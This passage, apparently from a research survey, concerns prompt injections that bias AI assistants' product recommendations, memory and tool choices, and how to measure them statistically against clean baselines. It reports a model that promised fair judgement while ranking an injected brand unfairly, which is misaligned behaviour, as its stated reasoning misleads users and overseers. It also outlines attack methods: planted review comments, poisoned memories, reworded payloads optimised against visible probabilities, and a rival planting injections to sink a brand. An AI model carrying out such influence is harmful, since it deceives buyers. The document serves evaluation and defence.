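Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not protect against two kinds of attack. The first affects only the agent's text output, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out this limit. The second stays within the permissions that the task requires, for example by making an agent choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

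A permitted message can also contain a biased summary. In one of Progent's examples, the user wants the assistant to summarize recent emails and send the summary to their Slack account. The policy fixes the recipient but allows any text in the message, so it would stop the assistant from sending the summary to a stranger but not from sending the user a misleading one.

The text-to-text harms that Narisetty and colleagues discuss include injected instructions that the assistant passes on to the user. An assistant that can't email the tax return might advise the user to upload it to a website. The user then carries out the harmful action, so there is no forbidden call for the software to detect. The researchers expect this gap to grow as agents produce more text that people act on.

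Planted memories are a partial exception. If the assistant saves memories through a tool, a permission rule could block all saves while the assistant is working with a web page. The assistant then could not save the comment's false preference for Tessel, but the rule would also block some memories the user wanted. It would not help if a separate memory manager saves the memories.

Scoring from the final state also misses biased recommendations. StakeBench counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's aim through an action, so a biased answer alone would not count. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues noted the related problem that even strict isolation of an agent's tools would not stop a hotel listing from injecting an instruction to always select that hotel. AgentDojo's scoring programs can read the assistant's answer as well as the changed state, so a tester could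 check whether the answer names the hotel. That would not show that the injection worked, however, because the hotel might also have been the best choice for the user.

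## Why a yes-or-no compliance test misses a bias

Suppose a tester asks an assistant many times which cordless vacuum cleaner to buy. When the review page is clean, the assistant names Tessel first in 30% of runs. When the page contains the planted comment, it names Tessel first in 40%. The comment's effect is the difference between those rates:

effect = P(Tessel first, comment present) − P(Tessel first, comment absent) = 40% − 30% = 10 percentage points

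Across 1,000 answers, the comment produces 100 extra recommendations for Tessel. Nobody reading the answers could pick out those 100, because the assistant would have recommended Tessel in another 300 anyway.

A compliance test uses only runs with the comment present. The table shows what a tester would find under four scoring rules, and what they would find under the same rules if the comment had no effect on the model.

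| Scoring rule | Model ignores the comment (30% → 30%) | Comment adds 10 points (30% → 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| One injected run | 30% chance of a yes | 40% chance of a yes |
| Yes if Tessel comes first more than half the time | No | No |
| Attack success rate | 30% | 40% |
| Yes if Tessel comes first in at least one of ten attempts | 97% chance of a yes | 99% chance of a yes |
| Difference from clean runs | 0 points | 10 points |

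A single run cannot show whether the comment biases the recommendation. It has a 60% chance of ending in a no even though the comment works, and a yes could be a recommendation that Tessel would have received anyway. Adding one clean run barely helps. If the runs are independent, the two results match 54% of the time, and in 18% of pairs Tessel comes first only in the clean run, which wrongly suggests that the comment hurt it.

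The "more than half" rule misses this 10-point effect, although an equal rise from 45% to 55% would change its result from no to yes. The attack success rate of 40% makes the comment's effect look four times as large as it is.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting injections in web pages, applies the at-least-one rule to attackers who can revise their text between attempts. The rule makes sense for theft, because stealing a tax return once is enough to cause harm. But if a brand is often recommended first even without an injection, the rule would count almost any text as a successful attack.

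### No baseline

The 30% in the example is invented, but real shopping advice also varies from one run to the next. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews by repeating the same queries. Answers changed on whether they named any brand or product in only 11% to 13% of queries, but on whether they called a product the best in 27% to 40%. The products ChatGPT recommended differed between repetitions about as much as they differed from those in AI Overviews.

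*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) cites similar results from earlier research. When the same model answered the same prompt twice in a day, the two sets of brands had a Jaccard similarity of 0.50 to 0.61. This is the number of brands in both sets divided by the number in either, so two lists of six brands that share four would score 0.50. Sets from two different providers had a similarity of 0.35. Compared with the rerun scores, this shows that switching providers changes the list more than asking the same model again does.

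Turning down a model's randomness doesn't remove the problem. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, notes that answers vary even at the setting meant to make them repeatable, partly because the hardware rounds numbers in its calculations. It recommends repeating each query and looking at the answers together.

An attack's success rate is misleading unless it is compared with how often the system recommends the target without the attack. A useless attack looks successful if the target is already recommended often, and a working attack can be missed if the target is rarely recommended. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) tested attacks that alter a recommender's training data to promote unpopular items. On a set of beauty products, the target appeared in 0.0105% of top-ten lists before the attack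 and 0.0405% after it. A success rate of 0.0405% looks like failure, but the target appeared almost four times as often as before. Although this attack isn't a prompt injection, a yes-or-no test could miss an injection that promotes an obscure brand for the same reason.

The comparison must also isolate the effect of the injection. Guo and Wei compare search rankings from a system with defenses and the same system without them. This measures the effect of the defenses, but measuring the effect of the injected pages would require a run without those pages.

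### Shifts below the threshold

An injection can raise the probability that a model gives the attacker's option without changing which option the model picks. Most assistants show only their final answer, so a tester can't see this shift in a single run. Wu and Lim (2026) could see it in *Decision Hijacking* because they tested Jev, a model that picks from a fixed list of options and reports a probability for each.

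In each of 510 cases, the researchers placed a harmful instruction in a tool result and gave Jev three options, including the attacker's tool. The instruction raised the probability of that tool by 4.3 percentage points on average, but Jev selected it in only 9 cases (1.8%). When the researchers added a phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, Jev never selected the attacker's tool, but the tool's probability was still 0.9 points higher on average than in runs without an injected instruction.

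An attacker who can see the probabilities can exploit such small shifts. Wu and Lim ran a program that tried 24 rewordings in each case and kept those that raised the score. This raised the average of the highest probabilities it found from 4.3% to 8.4%, and the success rate in fresh runs from 1.8% to 3.5%. Successes were concentrated in cases where Jev was already close to choosing the attacker's tool or where the attacker had written most of the text. Only one attack succeeded among the 468 cases with neither condition.

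Jev was choosing between actions, and most of the choices had an obvious right answer. Product comparisons are often much closer, as in the tests where false cues swayed GPT-4o toward slightly worse candidates but not clearly worse ones. A shift of a few points would probably change a recommendation more often than it changed Jev's choice of tool.

The results also depend on the tester's threshold. In tests of AI peer reviews, Li and colleagues measured separately whether a hidden instruction raised a paper's score above the score it got without the instruction, and whether the score reached 8 out of 10. An increase from 4 to 7 would count only under the first measure.

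Pulipaka and colleagues avoided a single threshold by rating a planted memory's influence on each conversation from 1 to 4:

- 1: no influence, or very little;
- 2: one mild or brief sign of the attacker's goal;
- 3: several clear signs over the course of the conversation;
- 4: the attacker's goal repeatedly dominates the assistant's behavior.

The table shows how often each model reached these levels in 200 conversations, half of them related to the planted memory.

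| Model | Rated 1 | Rated 2 to 4 | Rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 21.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.0% | 27.0% | 18.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.5% | 35.5% | 22.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.5% | 41.5% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.0% | 44.0% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 45.5% | 38.0% |

A yes-or-no test that required strong influence would have missed 26 of the 71 conversations in which the memory influenced Claude Sonnet 4.6. It would also have reversed the order of Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the gap between them is small either way. For a shopping question, a response rated 2 can do all the harm, since a buyer may remember only its one brief mention of Tessel.

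The ratings also have weaknesses. A language model assigned them, with instructions to choose the lower rating when unsure. The model's agreement with 50 human ratings was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It also judged each conversation without seeing a version with a clean memory, so even with four levels instead of two, it could have attributed a brand to the planted memory when the assistant would have mentioned that brand anyway.

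### When two judges disagree

*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a count of partial effects depends on the judge. The researchers, from a Tencent security lab, tested an August 2026 version of DeepSeek Harness, an open-source framework for building agents. They ran it 14,560 times with instructions injected into web pages, emails, documents and other content, and two judges scored the same runs.

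| Judge | Runs scored as full success | Runs scored as partial compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 819 (5.6%) | 298 (2.0%) |
| Language model | 772 (5.3%) | 1,060 (7.3%) |

The rule-based judge checked for specific evidence, such as a payment to the attacker's account. The other judge read the whole record and assessed whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted. It counted more partial cases because it included runs in which the agent changed its plan or supplied only some of the details the attacker needed. The judges nearly agreed on full successes, so reporting only those would have hidden their disagreement on partial ones.

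The larger count is not necessarily better, because some of the extra cases were runs in which the agent only quoted the attacker's marker text, which could be part of an honest warning. Ying and colleagues suggest using the language model's verdicts to choose which runs a person should review. Their "baseline" is the plainest version of the attack, so comparing other attacks with it shows how much their wording or disguise matters, but not how the agent behaves without an injection.

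The assessment also shows that a single success rate can hide differences between kinds of goal. Of the 35 goals, 32 required an action, and the other three required only that a marker string appear in the answer. The language-model judge scored attacks as fully successful in 2.5% of runs with action goals and 35.7% of runs with text goals. The combined rate was only 5.3% because most runs had action goals. Printing a marker is not a biased recommendation, so the 35.7% doesn't estimate how often an influence payload would work. But a low combined rate is poor evidence that an agent's answers are safe.

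Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, reports a partial effect without counting it as a success. CounterSteer is a defense that adjusts a model's internal activity as it reads tool results. Its evaluation has three tiers:

- **Compromise** means that the attacker's goal succeeded, either through a tool the attacker chose or through attacker-chosen content in the part of a legitimate call that the attacker was aiming for.
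- **Utility** measures how well the model still does the user's task.
- **Contamination** means that injected text ended up in some other legitimate call, which the attacker was not aiming for.

Contamination measures text that leaks into tool calls, so it would miss an answer that unfairly favored Tessel. A slanted summary might instead show up as lower utility, because in some of the tests a judge model compares each response with the tested model's response to the same task without an attack.

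The contamination figures show why a baseline matters. On one set of tests built from tool logs, 21.2% of attacked runs with gpt-oss-20b showed contamination with the defense on. The rate was 12.5% even without an attack, because the matching program sometimes flagged ordinary text. The 8.7-point difference is a better estimate of what got past the defense. For Qwen3-30B, another open model, the rates were 30.0% with an attack and 13.3% without one.

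### Tests that end too early or ask the wrong questions

If the comment tells the assistant to remember that the user prefers Tessel, the assistant's answer that day may still be a fair comparison. A tester who scores only that answer will record a "no" and won't test the wedding-present question a month later.

Pulipaka and colleagues point out that an injection the model ignores can remain in the conversation, in memory or in a file the assistant wrote, and that a later question can make it relevant. Their tests of influence ran for three to six turns, so the bias had more than one chance to appear. A test that ends at the recommendation can also mislead. In the experiments on proactive agents, one addition to the payload increased recommendations of the target but reduced purchases.

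Unrelated questions hide a bias by diluting it. If the share r of the test questions is related to the target, the rate over the whole test is:

overall rate = r × rate on related questions + (1 − r) × rate on unrelated questions

For GPT-5.5, the planted memory influenced 54% of related conversations and none of the unrelated ones. Half the conversations in the test were related, so the overall rate was 27%. If only one conversation in ten had been related, the overall rate would have been 5.4%, and a tester who asked only about an unrelated topic, such as tax, would have found no influence.

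Actions are somewhat easier to catch with unrelated questions than influence on conversations. Averaged over the six models, memories meant to cause an action did so in 12.2% of unrelated tasks, while memories meant to influence conversations affected 3.0% of unrelated conversations. On related tasks and conversations, the averages were 78.8% and 68.5%, respectively. A general set of test questions is therefore particularly bad at exposing memories meant to influence conversations, and a tester who doesn't know the target can't easily choose better questions.

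### When the injection backfires

All these failures make an effect look smaller or larger than it is. A compliance test can also miss an effect opposite to the one the attacker intended. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) found that an instruction meant to promote a product made some models recommend it much less.

Paeng gave models 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds and asked for the two best products. The target was the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, the subject of four of the documents. In one of these, a blog review, Paeng inserted the same instruction in three places, telling the model to recommend the target. Paeng left the other 39 documents unchanged. A run counted as a hit if the target was in the top two.

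| Model | Runs per condition | Hit rate, clean | Hit rate, with the instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 17% | 40% | +23 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 14% | 12% | −2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 26% | 8% | −18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 54% | 8% | −46 points |

Under a yes-or-no compliance test, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction in 8% of runs and resisted it in 92%. A tester would call it safe, even though the instruction, placed in a single blog review, had removed the product from nearly half of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would also score 8%, although the instruction affected it much less. Claude Haiku 4.5 would score slightly worse than both, at 12%, although the instruction hardly affected it.

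The Claude models never refused to answer or mentioned a problem instead of giving a ranking. They returned two products in the requested format, with other brands in the target's place, so a user would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

The same review could also help the target if it persuaded without giving an instruction. Paeng wrote a version with an emotional story, claims of being up to date, and a false claim that the product was number one. It raised the target's hit rate in Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 26% to 70%. A version that combined the persuasion with the instruction, and was three times as long as the original, lowered the rate to 2% in Sonnet and from 54% to 0% in Opus, but raised it from 17% to 67% in GPT-4o-mini.

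### The effect on unaltered documents

Opus recommended the target less often than it would have if it had disregarded the altered review. When Paeng replaced that review with one of a brand outside the comparison, leaving three unaltered documents about the target, Opus recommended the target in 28% of runs. With the same three documents and the combined version of the review, it never did. With the instruction alone, it did so in 8% of runs.

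The evidence for Sonnet is weaker. Its hit rate was 8% both with the review removed and with the instruction alone, as expected if it ignored the altered review and judged the rest normally.

The penalty appears to fall on the brand that the injection promotes, not on every document Opus reads. When Paeng put the injection in a document about Apple's earbuds instead, the Edifier rate went from 54% to 46%, a change small enough to be chance. A rival could therefore hurt Tessel by planting a comment demanding that the model recommend Tessel. Paeng presents this as a technical possibility and did not test it on a live service.

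Asking the model whether it noticed the injection would not have exposed the bias. In one test, Paeng required Opus to check each document for an injection and explain its reasoning before ranking the products. Opus detected the injection in all 50 runs and promised to judge the target fairly in 96% of them, but it ranked the target in the top two in only 4%. With clean documents and a different reasoning prompt, it ranked the target in the top two in 72% of runs. Its promise was therefore no evidence that its ranking was fair.

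A system prompt that warned about injections raised the rate in Opus from 8% to 20%. Telling the model to judge by battery life, price and other listed specifications, without mentioning injections, raised it to 36%. Neither restored the 54% rate seen without an injection.

### How far the result extends

This small workshop study covers one type of product in one language, and the models it tested are no longer the latest. Paeng placed all 40 documents directly in the input, so the results don't show what would happen if a search engine first chose which documents the model read.

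The results for other brands were also mixed. With the combined changes in one document about Apple's earbuds, the hit rate in Opus fell from 76% to 42%. For Samsung's earbuds, the rate fell from 34% to 20% in Opus, which could be chance, and rose from 28% to 40% in Sonnet. The rate rose more consistently in GPT models. In GPT-5.4, the newest one tested, the instruction raised the Edifier rate from 24% to 82%, although the altered document in that test was also three times as long.

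Paeng suggests that the difference comes from safety training. Anthropic trains Claude partly with Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the model's behavior, while OpenAI is known for training on human ratings of answers. The study did not vary the training method, so this explanation is untested. Claude Haiku 4.5 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it is also a Claude model but the combined version raised its rate from 14% to 48%. Model size could also matter. Paeng also acknowledges that a simpler reaction to the brand's name appearing next to suspicious text would produce the same results.

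The earlier experiments with an invented substance make a simple ranking of model families even less plausible. In them, the planted text contained no command, and the Claude models moved toward the attacker's listing while GPT 5.4 didn't move or moved away from it. Which family is easier to steer seems to depend on the kind of text, and a tester can't assume in advance which way a model will move.

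### What yes-or-no scoring does well

Attack success rate is usually a good measure for injections that trigger actions, because assistants almost never take those actions without an injection. If an assistant emails the tax return in 12% of injected runs and no clean ones, the effect is 12 percentage points, the same as the attack success rate. Wu and Lim checked this assumption by requiring Jev to select a safe action in the clean version of each case, and all 510 cases passed.

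Actions are also easier to judge than influence. For memories meant to cause an action, Pulipaka and colleagues had a judge decide whether the agent had performed or attempted it, or whether the case was unclear. They audited 80 of its verdicts and found two errors. This judge had an explicit record of tool calls and changed files, while the judge of influence had to decide how much a conversation leaned toward a goal.

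A yes-or-no outcome can also reveal a bias if the tester repeats the test and compares the results with a baseline. Each run behind Paeng's hit rate gives only a yes or a no, but comparing the clean and injected rates shows the rise in GPT-4o-mini and the fall in Opus. *SafeGEO* (2026) tests 22 ways of rewriting a source so that an agent recommends its product, and it also uses a yes-or-no outcome, whether the target is among the top three recommendations.

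*SafeGEO* compares each manipulated source with the original and with a truthful rewrite in the same format. The truthful rewrite is useful because a page can also rise in the rankings for honest reasons, such as a clearer layout. Another yes-or-no measure records whether the top-ranked product violates one of the user's firm requirements. If Tessel reached the top three more often with a manipulated page than with a truthful one, the manipulative content would be the likely cause. If Tessel came first despite exceeding the user's price limit, the advice would also be plainly wrong.

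A compliance test's main fault is therefore the missing comparison, but its binary score also discards information, and the threshold determines what it discards. Paeng used the top two as the threshold because the top one gave too few hits, while the top three blurred the difference between the instruction alone and the combined version. If an injection moved Tessel from fifth place to third, a top-two measure would record a no with or without the injection. A top-three measure would detect that change, but neither measure would detect the bias if the answer kept the same order but left out Tessel's short battery life.

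## Measuring a bias against a clean baseline

A tester can find bias that a compliance test misses by asking the same questions with and without the injected text and comparing the answers. A difference is convincing evidence of bias only if the two sets of runs are otherwise the same and the difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

### The procedure

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the planted comment makes an assistant favor Tessel.

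1. Write questions near to the target and far from it. A near question might ask what to buy for a flat with a dog, and a far one might ask about tax. Near questions should include close comparisons, which a weak bias can tip, and no question should name Tessel.
2. Save the web pages, because a live search may return different ones each time. Keep the web addresses, system prompt, memories and model version the same throughout.
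3. Make three versions of the review page: one without the comment, one with a neutral comment of equal length in the same place, and one with the planted comment.
4. Keep the order of the products the same in all three versions, or balance it.
5. Run each question with each version in a new conversation, and repeat. Alternate the versions, so that an unannounced update to the assistant affects all of them equally.
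6. Score the answers without knowing which version produced them.
7. Compare the planted comment with the neutral one, and the neutral one with no comment. Report near and far questions separately.

### Controls for length and position

The neutral comment is necessary because even irrelevant text can change a choice. In a recruitment test by Tang and colleagues, GPT-4o chose a particular weaker candidate in 13.0% of cases. Adding irrelevant text to that candidate's entry raised the rate to 28.0%, while an executive's endorsement raised it to 26.5% and a command to choose the candidate raised it to 38.5%.

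The command added 25.5 points over the clean rate but only 10.5 over the irrelevant text. The endorsement added 13.5 points over the clean rate and nothing over the irrelevant text. The comparison with irrelevant text is rough because the researchers did not match that text to the length of each cue. A good control should also name Tessel as often as the planted comment does; otherwise, part of the measured effect could come from repeating the name.

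Paeng tested whether document length could explain why an injected instruction made two Claude models recommend a pair of earbuds less often. Paeng replaced one review of 3,562 characters with about 10,545 characters from two other reviews of the same earbuds. The hit rate rose from 54% to 66% in Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 40% in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both increases could be due to chance, but the instruction had cut both rates to 8%, so length probably didn't cause that drop. Any way of lengthening a document also changes its content. Here the longer text contained more evidence about the earbuds, so Paeng does not present the test as a pure measure of length.

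A listing's position can matter as much as its wording. Davidson and colleagues ran experiments with an invented substance, placing the listing that carried the seller's statement at the top, middle or bottom of a list of seven. Without any planted search result, a supplement reached the top two in 39% of trials from the top of the list, 23% from the middle and 15% from the bottom. If Tessel was listed first more often in the injected runs than in the clean ones, a tester could mistake a position effect like this for the effect of the comment.

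Davidson and colleagues kept the listing in the same place in both runs of each pair, which isolates the injected text but measures its effect at only one position. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, instead ran each list in all its rotations. Three products would appear as ABC, BCA and CAB, so each occupies every position once. A list of ten needs ten runs. Rotation does not balance which product follows which, since B still comes right after A in two of the three orders.

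### Measures and what they miss

Suppose the tester asks each of 100 near questions twice, once with the neutral comment and once with the planted one, and records whether Tessel comes first each time.

| | First with planted comment | Not first with planted comment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First with neutral comment | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| Not first with neutral comment | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

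The next table applies the common measures to this example. Davidson and colleagues define the rank-based measures, and Tang and colleagues define the bias success rate and the robustness rate. The top k are the first k places in the ranking, and here k is 1.

| Measure | Formula | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in hit rate | Hit rate with the injection − hit rate without it | 40% − 30% = 10 points | Moves that do not cross the cutoff |
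| Entry rate | Pairs in which the target enters the top k ÷ pairs in which it starts outside | 14 ÷ 70 = 20% | Losses among targets that start inside |
| Exit rate | Pairs in which the target leaves the top k ÷ pairs in which it starts inside | 4 ÷ 30 = 13% | Gains among targets that start outside |
| Change in reciprocal rank | Average of (1 ÷ new rank − 1 ÷ old rank) | Fifth to third: 1/3 − 1/5 = 0.13 | Most movement low in the list |
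| Normalized rank change | Places gained ÷ places available above, or places lost ÷ places available below, with a minus sign | Fifth to third: 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | Whether the move was near enough the top to matter |
| Bias success rate | Injected runs that choose the target ÷ all injected runs | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% | How often the model would choose it anyway |
| Robustness rate | Pairs with the same choice ÷ all pairs | 70 ÷ 100 = 70%, if 44 of the 56 pairs without Tessel name the same rival twice | Whether the changes favor the target |
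| Mention rate | Answers that name the target ÷ all answers | 60% with the injection, 45% without | Whether the answer praises the target or warns against it |

Entry and exit rates together determine the new hit rate:

new hit rate = old hit rate × (1 − exit rate) + (1 − old hit rate) × entry rate

In the example, this is 0.30 × 0.867 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.40. The exit rate is useful when an injection backfires. Davidson and colleagues found that the planted search result often pushed supplements and beauty products out of GPT 5.4's top two, and an average over all listings partly hides this effect.

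When the added text has no effect, the entry and exit rates are both zero only if the model always gives the same ranking. Most assistants vary their rankings, so Tessel will also enter and leave first place between two clean runs. The tester should run the clean version twice and use the entry and exit rates between those runs as the baseline. The robustness rate needs the same correction.

A model can have a low robustness rate even when its choices improve. In Tang and colleagues' test, when a weaker job candidate's entry contained a command to hire that candidate, Gemini 3 Pro had a robustness rate of 71.0%. Its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 94.5%, so nearly all the changes were from a worse candidate to the best one.

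The tester should choose the cutoff before seeing the results, since trying several and reporting the most striking one makes a false alarm more likely. Davidson and colleagues used the top two for their main results. They also calculated the rate for every cutoff from one to six, and their conclusions didn't change.

None of these measures detects a warmer tone or an omitted warning. To catch omissions, the tester can list the important facts about each product in advance and record which ones each answer includes. If 60 of 100 clean answers mention Tessel's short battery life and only 35 injected answers do, the comment has probably suppressed a warning.

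### Checking a model that grades tone

Tone and emphasis are harder to count, so researchers often use a language model to grade them. The grader should see only the assistant's answer, not the planted comment. Hiding other irrelevant details also helps. Song and colleagues had a model judge whether search results met users' requirements, and removed web addresses and site names so that a preference for certain sites could not affect its verdicts.

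They then compared its verdicts with human labels on a sample of 850 results. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. Alpha was 0.65 to 0.75 between the model and the people, depending on the subject, and 0.67 to 0.72 among the people, so the model was about as reliable as another human grader.

Davidson and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade whether 6,400 answers identified the planted claim as manipulation. Haiku graded the answers twice, and its grades matched 99.9% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, from a different developer, agreed with Haiku on 98.8% of the answers. Agreement between the two models is the stronger check, because a single model can repeat its own mistakes.

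That also sounds better than it is. Haiku flagged 2.0% of the answers and Gemini 0.8%, and two graders who flagged those shares at random would agree about 97.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

This gives 0.56 for the two graders. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.99 for the same grades. For a rare label, comparing the flagged answers directly is clearer. Gemini flagged fewer than half of the answers that Haiku flagged, and no others.

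Agreement also depends on the question. Kappa was 0.94 for whether an answer accepted the planted claim at face value, but only 0.25 for whether it treated the claim as one factor among several, and 0.38 for whether it credited the claim but gave other factors more weight. Grading emphasis requires a judgment like the last two, so good agreement on simpler labels is not evidence that emphasis grades will be reliable.

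An overall agreement rate can hide a model whose answers are hard to grade. Three graders assessed whether answers that mentioned the invented term treated it as real. All three agreed on 87.9% of these answers overall, but on only 10.2% of those from GPT 5.4 mini.

Grading errors usually make a bias look smaller. If the grader flags 80% of slanted answers and wrongly flags 10% of fair ones, a true difference of 10 points appears as:

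(0.80 − 0.10) × 10 = 7 points

The tester can divide the measured difference by 0.70 to recover the true difference, provided the grader makes the same errors with and without the injection. People should therefore check answers from both conditions.

### How many runs a test needs

Each run either puts Tessel first or does not, so the measured rate varies by chance, like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. The standard error is the typical size of that variation:

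standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a measured rate is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of independent runs. For a rate of 30% and 50 runs, the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 50), or about 6.5 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured value. If the tester repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The standard error of a difference between two separate sets of runs combines the variation in both:

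√(p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n)

With 50 runs per condition and measured rates of 30% and 40%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −9 to +29 points, so the comment might have a large effect or none.

To choose the number of runs in advance, the tester sets two error rates. A 5% significance level means that a comment with no effect would produce a false alarm in 5% of experiments. A power of 80% means that the experiment would detect a true effect of the chosen size four times out of five. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84. For true rates of 30% and 40%, which average 35%, the number of runs per condition is:

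n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60)]² ÷ (0.40 − 0.30)²

n = (1.322 + 0.563)² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 356

With 356 runs per condition, the interval around a measured difference of 10 points would be about 3 to 17 points. With 50 runs per condition, the experiment would detect a true difference of that size about 18% of the time. Smaller effects require more runs, and detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take about 1,380 per condition.

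In Paeng's study, fifty runs per condition were enough to detect a drop from 54% to 8%, but too few to confirm a drop from 34% to 20% for Samsung's earbuds, which Paeng calculates would have needed about 160. The smaller drop could be real, but the test couldn't distinguish it from chance.

These calculations assume independent runs. If the tester asks one question 356 times, the result may apply only to that question. If the tester asks 20 questions 18 times each, answers to the same question will tend to resemble one another, so the simple formula will make the interval too narrow. Song and colleagues dealt with this by bootstrapping whole requests. They repeatedly drew a random sample of requests, kept all the comparisons from each request together, and recalculated the result to see how much it varied.

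### A paired test

If each question appears in both conditions, the tester can compare the answers question by question. In the earlier example of 100 questions, Tessel had the same result for 82, moved into first place for 14, and dropped out of first place for 4.

McNemar's test uses only those 18 changes. If the comment had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. The result is therefore significant at the 5% level. In a standard test that ignored the pairing, a difference of at least 10 points would occur by chance about 14% of the time, so the result would not be significant.

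Some questions suit Tessel better than others, and pairing removes that variation by comparing answers to the same question. If the model's randomness caused all the variation, pairing would not help. Paeng fixed the document order for each numbered run, which would allow pairing. However, Paeng used Fisher's exact test, which treats the clean and injected runs as separate groups.

### When nothing happens in 40 runs

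A result of zero also has a margin of error. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, tested combinations of defenses with 40 runs for each type of attack. They note that no successes in 40 runs still allows a true success rate of up to 8.8%. This comes from the Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works better than the simple one for very low or high rates. For zero successes, its upper limit is:

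1.96² ÷ (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 ÷ 43.84 ≈ 8.8%

If the true rate were 8.8%, all 40 attempts would still fail about 2.5% of the time (0.912⁴⁰). The same limit applies if Tessel never appears in 40 answers about tax.

The interval accounts for chance but not for a change of attack. In Chen and colleagues' study, one set of four defenses stopped all 240 standard attacks, so the upper limit on the success rate would be about 1.6% if the runs were independent. When the researchers wrote attacks specifically for that set of defenses, 8 out of 100 succeeded.

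### Testing many possible targets

A tester who doesn't know which brand an injection promotes has to check all of them. Suppose there are 20 brands and the injection affects none. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each brand's result must be significant at 0.25% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even when the tests are related, such as when one brand's rise pushes another down. It also makes real effects harder to detect, so finding a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 680 runs per condition instead of 356.

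The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged brands, and Song and colleagues used it with a limit of 5%. The tester first calculates a p-value for each brand, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the injection had no effect. The tester then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold. With 20 brands, the threshold is 1/20 of 5% for the smallest p-value, 2/20 of 5% for the next, and so on. The tester finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold and flags that brand and all those before it.

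If the three smallest p-values were 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007, their limits would be 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, and the method would flag all three brands. Bonferroni would flag only one. Using one set of runs to find a suspicious brand and a fresh set to test only that brand takes less compute.

### The baseline is not a neutral truth

A clean baseline shows how the assistant behaves without the injected text, and that behavior may already be unfair. Song and colleagues studied this with 12 models and 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or academic papers. The models searched the live web and chose from lists of up to ten results, where each result had a title, a short extract and a web address.

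The researchers compared results that met the same requirements and held the same position in the list but came from different sites. Every model favored some sites and avoided others. All 12 favored Walmart, while only two favored Target, another general retailer. Ten favored Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

These preferences could outweigh the user's requirements. The researchers also paired results so that one met every requirement the other met, plus one more, and counted the cases in which the model chose exactly one of the two. The table shows how often the model chose the worse result, as a median across models and subjects.

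| Site of the worse result | Site of the better result | Worse result chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Favored | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Favored | 2% |

Some of this could reflect real differences that the requirements did not cover. To isolate the effect of the site's name and address, Song and colleagues swapped them between two results and left the titles and extracts unchanged. In shopping, appearing to come from a favored site raised a product's chance of being chosen by 19 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model. The effect was smaller for accommodation and academic papers.

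A tester must keep the web address the same in every condition. If the clean review were on a favored site and the injected copy on an unfamiliar one, the test would measure the effect of changing the site as well as the effect of the comment.

Training may explain some of these preferences. The researchers trained three small models to choose the better of two products, and labeled the better one as coming from a particular made-up site in 80% of the examples. Afterwards, the models chose that site's product in 70% to 75% of comparisons between equally good products, up from about 50%. A site's name can be useful evidence when information is missing, but these models relied on it even when neither product was better.

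Even if the comment raises Tessel's rate from 30% to 40%, 30% may not have been the right rate. Tessel might deserve more recommendations but be sold mainly on sites that the model avoids, or the "clean" pages might contain another company's injection. An injection could also lead an assistant to recommend the product that best meets the user's needs. To judge whether the advice is good, the tester has to compare it with the user's requirements as well as the baseline.

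## Finding influence payloads in text and in the model's internal activity

Measuring a bias against a clean baseline takes hundreds of answers, and users may act on some of them before the measurement is finished. Other detectors work before the model answers, by inspecting a link, a page, the accounts that published the page, or the model's internal activity as it reads.

### Searching links for telltale words

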